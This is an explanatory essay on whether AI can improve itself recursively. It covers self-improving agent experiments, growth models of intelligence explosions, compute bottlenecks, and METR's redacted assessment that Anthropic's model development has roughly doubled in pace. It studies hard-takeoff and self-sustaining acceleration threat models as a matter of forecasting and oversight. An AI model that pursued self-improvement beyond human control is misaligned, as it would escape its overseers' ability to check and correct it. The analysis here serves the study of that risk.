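In a September 2026 preprint on what they call "the last AI built by humans", Duan and colleagues in China proposed a five-level scale. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the lower levels as largely human-led. At higher levels, systems find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and at Level 5 they improve the way they improve. The scale is useful for describing how much a system does without people, but a high level is not evidence of progress, because a system could run its whole improvement process alone without getting any better.

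How well an older program called STOP worked depended on the language model it used. STOP has an "improver", a program that uses a language model to make other programs better, and it runs the improver on the improver's own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. This resembles an idea of John von Neumann's that Jiang Zhang and colleagues apply to language models. He thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build ever more capable ones.

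A rising score cannot show whether the improver has become better, because the system it works on changes at the same time. Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the gain that improver *I* can be expected to produce when it works on system *s*. The improver has become better at that point if

*g*(*s*, *I*<sub>new</sub>) > *g*(*s*, *I*<sub>old</sub>)

for the same *s* and the same budget. An ordinary run shows only the old improver working on the old system and the new improver working on the new system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an example in which any improver would add 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B. If the old improver happened to work on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good, although the two are equally good. The remedy is a "swap test", which runs both improvers on identical copies of one system.

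Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. In 26 of those 90, they claimed a better improver (the part that makes the improvements), but only four studies compared the old and new improvers from the same starting point with the same budget. The results were mixed for STOP, while the newer improver did better in the other three. In one of those three, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the original improver added 4.9 points to a system's score and the rewritten one added 7.2. Gains from the rewritten improver lasted longer and reached a higher ceiling, but they still levelled off. These results are evidence that a program can make its own improver better, but they don't show that the advantage grows with each rewrite, which an intelligence explosion would need.

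The evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine is less direct. When its researchers had the original agent make every change, progress soon tapered off, so letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the two runs produced different agents along the way, so this was not a swap test. The Hyperagents researchers came closer by moving evolved agents to the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues do not count this as a swap test either, because the part that solves tasks moved with the part that makes changes. In a further experiment, which partly answers that objection, the Hyperagents team attributed nearly all of the benefit to the part that makes changes.

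Luck can also make a program appear to improve. Suppose that a loop tries 99 useless changes and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, Chen and colleagues calculate that it will accept about four of them. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. For an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks on a 200-task test, that is an apparent gain of about seven percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain is far too large to explain this way, but a five-point gain could be luck. Repeating the whole run would help to distinguish luck from real improvement, but only 22 per cent of the 90 studies had tested the results of two or more runs.

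An AI assistant did much of the classification for this audit, and it made many mistakes. Where it disagreed with a human reader on a random sample, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. The sample suggests that the mistakes made the studies look better tested than they were. An independent coder checked the comparisons between improvers, so the figure of four in 26 is more reliable than most of the others.

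It is also unclear whether self-rewriting is worth the resources it uses. *Dalek* cites an experiment in which automatically rewriting the scaffold did not consistently beat letting the model spend more computation on each problem, when both methods had the same amount of feedback and total computation.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves was "nonsense". He pointed out that software has improved itself through feedback for decades. He argued that to build more powerful successors, an AI would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world, all of which it currently depends on people to do.

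Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks where the "self" begins and ends. A system needs a signal of which changes are better, and that signal usually comes from a test that people designed. He expects a closed loop without fresh input to feed back on itself, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas because they have had the same training. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. They could do the engineering, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

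There is good evidence that the signal matters. Jiang Zhang and colleagues report that models which revise their answers using only their own criticism stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields. Of these, 53 were in fields where work can be checked by running code or a simulation, or by trying to reproduce a known result. They found no loops in economics, history or philosophy, although models answer exam questions in those fields about as well as in many fields that have loops. The reason seems to be that work in those three fields is harder to check. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification was the real obstacle to autonomous systems, and that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve.

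One reply is that the sceptics read too much into the word "self". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it "in a purely structural way", for a process whose results feed back into the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the process to include people, automatic tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. This broader definition is a good answer to the charge that human involvement makes the idea nonsense. But it weakens the case for a hard takeoff, because the people involved may be the kind of slow step Thorstad warned about.

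The more important disagreement is therefore whether AI can improve itself without people. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine and a co-founder of the company Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak that solutions already exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement. He compared self-improving AI today with image generation a decade ago, shortly before its pictures became realistic. Schmidhuber expects robots to solve the hardware problem by operating tools and machines and eventually building more robots like themselves. Both answers are predictions, and no system tested so far has chosen its own goal, built its own chips and trained its own successor. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that people might hand over responsibility so gradually that there would never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

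## When do repeated improvements speed up, and when do they fade?

Even if every AI system builds a better successor, progress can accelerate, hold steady or slow down. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets out the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), beginning with an equation that economists often use for technology that helps people invent more technology. Let *A* be some measure of an AI system's capability:

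rate of increase of *A* = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

The constant *k* sets the pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much faster a more capable system improves. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly gain, so *A* grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, as with compound interest. If *r* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the yearly gain, so percentage growth keeps falling. If *r* is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising.

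Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and is initially growing at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The time each doubling takes is then:

| Exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* = 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| *r* = 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| *r* = 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. When *r* is 2, each takes half as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 years. The equation therefore puts *A* at infinity in year ten, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Proponents claim only that such a curve could fit a real burst of progress for a while, just as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a population that later levels off.

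### Adding artificial researchers

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that helps to explain what determines the exponent. In the form that Ord uses, it is:

rate of increase of *A* = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* measures the returns to parallel effort and is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If *λ* is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond.

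With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*. This is below 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find, so growth fades. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown.

AI could make the number of researchers grow much faster. Suppose that an AI system can do research as well as a person, and let *A* now measure its computational efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. Ignoring the human researchers, and writing *C* for the compute that runs the artificial ones, the supply of labour is:

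*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of increase of *A* = *δ* × *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

If compute stays fixed, this is the simple growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies percentage growth by 2<sup>*λ*</sup> because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2<sup>*β*</sup> because the problems are harder, so growth accelerates when *λ* is greater than *β*. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. With the values swapped, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more time than the last.

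Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use *r* for a different quantity, *λ*/*β*, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their *r* must also exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, since *λ*/*β* is above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*. But with *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, their *r* is 1.5, while the exponent in the growth equation is 1.2. Eth and Davidson argue from past software research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The economists Whitfill and Wu also think this possible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but they describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed.

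The calculation assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Each unit of compute yields more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In that model the tasks complement each other, so a large surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. A laboratory with a million artificial programmers might still have to wait for a few people to decide which projects to pursue. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a similar conclusion about human judgement, but the paper's stylised model largely assumes that conclusion.

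In another respect, the calculation may be too cautious. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour, in which artificial researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

### Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

Artificial researchers need compute for their experiments as well as for their thinking. If every new idea needs a large test run, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could leave millions of them waiting to run experiments. But researchers with more time to think could choose better experiments, or learn from small ones what would otherwise require a large one.

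In economics, the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times as many researchers as before but the same amount of compute, and the two inputs have equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If *σ* is 2, the laboratory's effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. If *σ* is 0.5, the effort almost doubles, and adding more researchers could never raise it past double.

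Whitfill and Wu define an "intelligence explosion" as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. They study one driven only by software, with all other inputs held fixed. If *σ* is above 1, the earlier condition still applies, and growth explodes when *λ* is greater than *β*. If *σ* is below 1, compute eventually limits the research effort, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

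The estimate of *σ* comes from comparing research compute per employee with the cost of employees relative to compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, compute and employees are probably good substitutes.

| What counts as the input | Estimated *σ* | Implication |
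| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research compute | 2.58 | Researchers can readily replace compute |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Researchers can hardly replace experiments at all |

The second estimate is below zero, which is impossible in their model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates differ because the largest models kept growing. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but an experiment on a model of nearly the largest size became more expensive. The same spending can therefore be interpreted as a laboratory choosing compute over people or as a laboratory paying more for experiments it needs.

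The data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had a ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024. They applied that ratio, one to three, to every company in every year, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt, because Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

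In response to the worry about compute, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This helps if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size, but not if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, because a better algorithm improves both by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Laboratories could also give teams random amounts of each, which would be more convincing but much more expensive.

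A bottleneck might still allow a large burst of progress. In the example with equal weights and a *σ* of 0.8, adding unlimited researchers would raise research effort up to sixteenfold before limited compute prevented further gains.

### Generation time

The growth equations describe continuous improvement, but AI development happens in rounds. A laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. In the doubling example that Chalmers took from Solomonoff, the rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and computer speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

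Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips:

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Years elapsed, no minimum | Years elapsed, 3-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 8 | 256 times | 3.98 | 4.75 |
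| 12 | 4,096 times | 3.999 | 5.75 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. After that, the version with a minimum no longer reaches a singularity, but its speed still grows exponentially, rising sixteenfold every year.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed model that included spending. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once artificial computer scientists had doubled the research community. The date of the "infinity point" depended on spending. If one year's spending at the starting price could buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the infinity point was less than five years away. With a tenth of that spending it was about 11 years away, and with a hundredth, more than 21. Solomonoff warned that an infinity in a scientific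 equation usually means the equation is no longer valid. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

Solomonoff also doubted that parallel effort has diminishing returns for machines. In an afterthought to the essay, he argued that two scientists can share only what they can put into words, while all parts of one large machine could share everything. He conjectured, without measurements, that a machine *n* times as large might therefore do much more than *n* times as much science. In Jones's equation, this would put *λ* above 1, which would make acceleration far easier.

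Ord worked out in general how the mathematics changes when improvement comes in separate rounds. If *A* starts at 1 and each round takes a year and adds *A*<sup>2</sup> to *A*, then after successive years *A* is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite on every date because only finitely many rounds have taken place. In the continuous equation with the same numbers (*k* = 1 and *r* = 2), *A* would reach infinity after one year.

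He then allowed the generation time to change from round to round, and proved that *A* reaches infinity by a finite date only if two things are true:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite.
2. The gains, added together, have no upper limit.

Even enormous gains in each round do not produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, the total time is finite, and *A* reaches infinity even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to it. That total is about 100 years, so a singularity need not come soon.

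The result depends on the generation time, not the doubling time. In the example where each round adds *A*<sup>2</sup>, the doubling time falls towards zero because each round contains more doublings than the last, but every round still takes a year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He concludes that explosive growth would ordinarily be faster than exponential but without a singularity, even though this case looks like an oddity in the continuous equations. This is a strong argument against a literal singularity, but a much weaker one against a hard takeoff, which needs only a few very productive rounds of improvement. If each round took a month and made a system ten times as capable, four months would produce a ten-thousandfold gain. The more important questions are therefore how short a round can be and how much it can achieve.

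Some rounds are already short, such as those that redesign a scaffold, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to develop. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. He sketches an explosion in four phases:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
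2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches some limit and levels off.

Progress could stop well before software reaches the greatest intelligence physically possible, because of the chips, the type of algorithm, a shortage of data about some subject, or a weakness in the system that started the process. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the size of the explosion partly from how far current software is from its limits.

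### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress has already crossed the threshold into self-sustaining acceleration, where it would keep speeding up even if compute, human staff and other outside inputs stopped growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, so by their definitions a self-sustaining acceleration can happen without an intelligence explosion.

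Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent.

(return to research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) > 1

The return to research is the same *λ*/*β* that Eth and Davidson use. In the simple model where AI does all the research, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1 per cent, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to *λ* > *β*. In a real laboratory, people and experiments also contribute to research, so the effect of better AI is usually smaller.

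When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Tripling a model's training compute adds about seven points on this index, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. For the feedback to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

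They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, but more recently Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, whereas 15 per cent would compound to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so the feedback may well be weaker than 9 per cent.

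This is reasonable evidence that the feedback has, on average, been too weak to sustain itself, but the margin is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort is still tripling, this would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the current feedback. But research effort has probably grown faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold again. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point is increasing.

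Crossing the threshold might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI improves only some of the steps in training, the others will eventually hold up progress, as in Thorstad's argument about slow steps. Systems might also get rapidly better at optimising code, which helps them improve algorithms, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Slower loops could keep progress going, however. For instance, better AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data to relieve some of the bottlenecks.

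Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold using a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the improvement fades. More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress alone does not show that AI is driving its own acceleration. The number can also rise above 1 before anybody notices a change of pace.

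In Burtsev's model, each cycle can multiply an improvement by at most the reproduction number, however much research a laboratory does. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain grows by at most 50% every six months. He also shows that an industry can cross the threshold of 1 even when no single laboratory has. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and improvements at the other laboratory add 0.3. Their combined number is 1.1, so improvements that would have faded inside either laboratory grow as they pass between them.

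Even with good measurements, people might not be able to predict how far an acceleration will go. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. In many economic models this would count as the beginning of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite on every date. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the process, which three months of data cannot show. Ord suggests that regulators could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

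### What is the number measuring?

All these equations need a numerical value for *A*, but there is no agreed way to put intelligence on such a scale. People disagree about what intelligence is. Benchmarks measure what a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites, defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. If one system passes a physics exam after studying a thousand books and another does equally well after studying ten, Chollet would call the second more intelligent. Even people who agree on a definition would have to decide how much mathematics counts compared with, say, planning or persuasion.

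People could agree on which of two systems is more intelligent and still disagree about how much more intelligent it is. As with chess ratings, the same progress can be exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on the logarithm of that scale. Whether intelligence is growing faster than exponentially may therefore depend on the scale. A claim that it is heading for a singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity rises without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

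Some scales do create misleading singularities. A system that makes a mistake in one of every thousand tasks completes about 1,000 tasks between failures. If it stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, although its success rate has risen only from 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from new experience or having original ideas.

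Modellers often avoid the problem by measuring efficiency instead. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. Such gains are measurable, but they show only that a laboratory can reproduce an old ability with less compute. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current methods good at work that has no clear way to score the answers.

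## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Until then, outsiders had to rely mainly on what AI companies chose to publish about themselves.

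### Anthropic's own figures

According to Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware reported further figures from the company. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

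None of these numbers measures how quickly Claude improves. Speeding up one piece of code shortens a training run only to the extent that the code was slowing the run. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic had filed to go public only days before.

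The code figure may still be useful evidence. Thomas Kwa of METR tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. But Kwa (2026) had to assume that each line of code was as good and as concise as a line from before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. If a model writes 200 lines for a job that a person would do in 50, the amount of code quadruples without any more work getting done.

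In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI development tasks that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, a figure mentioned in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This is a very fast rise, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

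### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

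METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. But METR could not use the unreleased models freely, as Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The interviews left out especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted.

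The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic had previously reported 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

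In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with Mythos, in progress that otherwise continued at the old rate. For example, suppose that an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and that one unusually large model adds another 9. The gain for that year is 1.9 times the usual gain, but the next year's gain would be back to 10. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. They do make it less likely, but a few models from a few months are not much data to measure a new trend.

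The confidence interval does not include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that under other reasonable choices METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two possible explanations for the difference:

- Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates how much the company has sped up.
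- Other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide to real progress.

METR judges from all the evidence it saw that the pace has about doubled on "well-specified tasks", though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this judgement but disagreed about some of it. They had good reason to be cautious beforehand, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute should make a large acceleration hard.

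The estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on work that is easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because AECI has sometimes understated how much the models' practical effects were growing.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A laboratory can speed up by hiring more people, buying more computers or having a good idea. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the company's faster pace only if that growth had also sped up. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause.

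METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the guess is right and Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the pace would have risen by about 20 per cent without AI.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not translate directly into a gain for the company.

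People can honestly overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Suppose an engineer asks Claude for a chart that would have taken an hour to make by hand, and gets it in five minutes. The engineer has done that task 12 times as fast, but might not have made the chart at all without Claude. METR therefore asks about the value of people's work as well as their speed. In the survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR questioned whether even these gains were that large.

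Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for an earlier claim by Anthropic. If AI really made its employees four times as productive, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level.

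Parallel research effort has diminishing returns in Jones's equation, so even a true gain of 12 times would speed up progress by less than that. If *λ* is 0.5, twelve times the research effort makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower that further. The polls and METR's estimate therefore disagree less than they appear to, although this doesn't make the polls any more reliable.

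METR's interviews suggest that people still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mostly as an assistant and less by working entirely on its own, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

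Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. They cannot judge whether 80 per cent is a sensible guess, or whether the data on algorithms point to a different cause. The problem is worse because, METR reports, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

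Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

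The risk of helping rivals is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one against letting more outsiders see them in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that the United States Congress should demand the full report. A second group of evaluators with the same access could also check METR's judgement without publishing anything sensitive. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the coming weeks.

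### The August risk report

Anthropic had already written in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this because its models were starting to score so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer show much improvement.

METR also read a private version of the report. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less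 than two".

The public wording was literally consistent with the central estimate, but most readers would probably have concluded that Anthropic was well below 2, which it was not. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The factor in the August report also has a different baseline from METR's main estimate. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with progress before October 2025. If the pace is now 2 times what it was in that earlier period and would be 1.2 times without AI, AI is multiplying it by about 1.7. The true factor would be somewhat higher, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. A laboratory's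 pace could therefore double while AI's contribution was still less than a factor of two.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions (METR, 2026).

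Shortly before METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have met it already.

### Reasons to doubt a strong feedback loop

AECI consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and AI agents do worse when the task is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran the kind of experiment Salvaggio cites, using questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail at research, but they show how an assistant could save its users a lot of time and still be unable to replace them, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

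Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself and would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. By contrast, the central figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates depend on uncertain measurements of research effort, so neither is a good reason for confidence.

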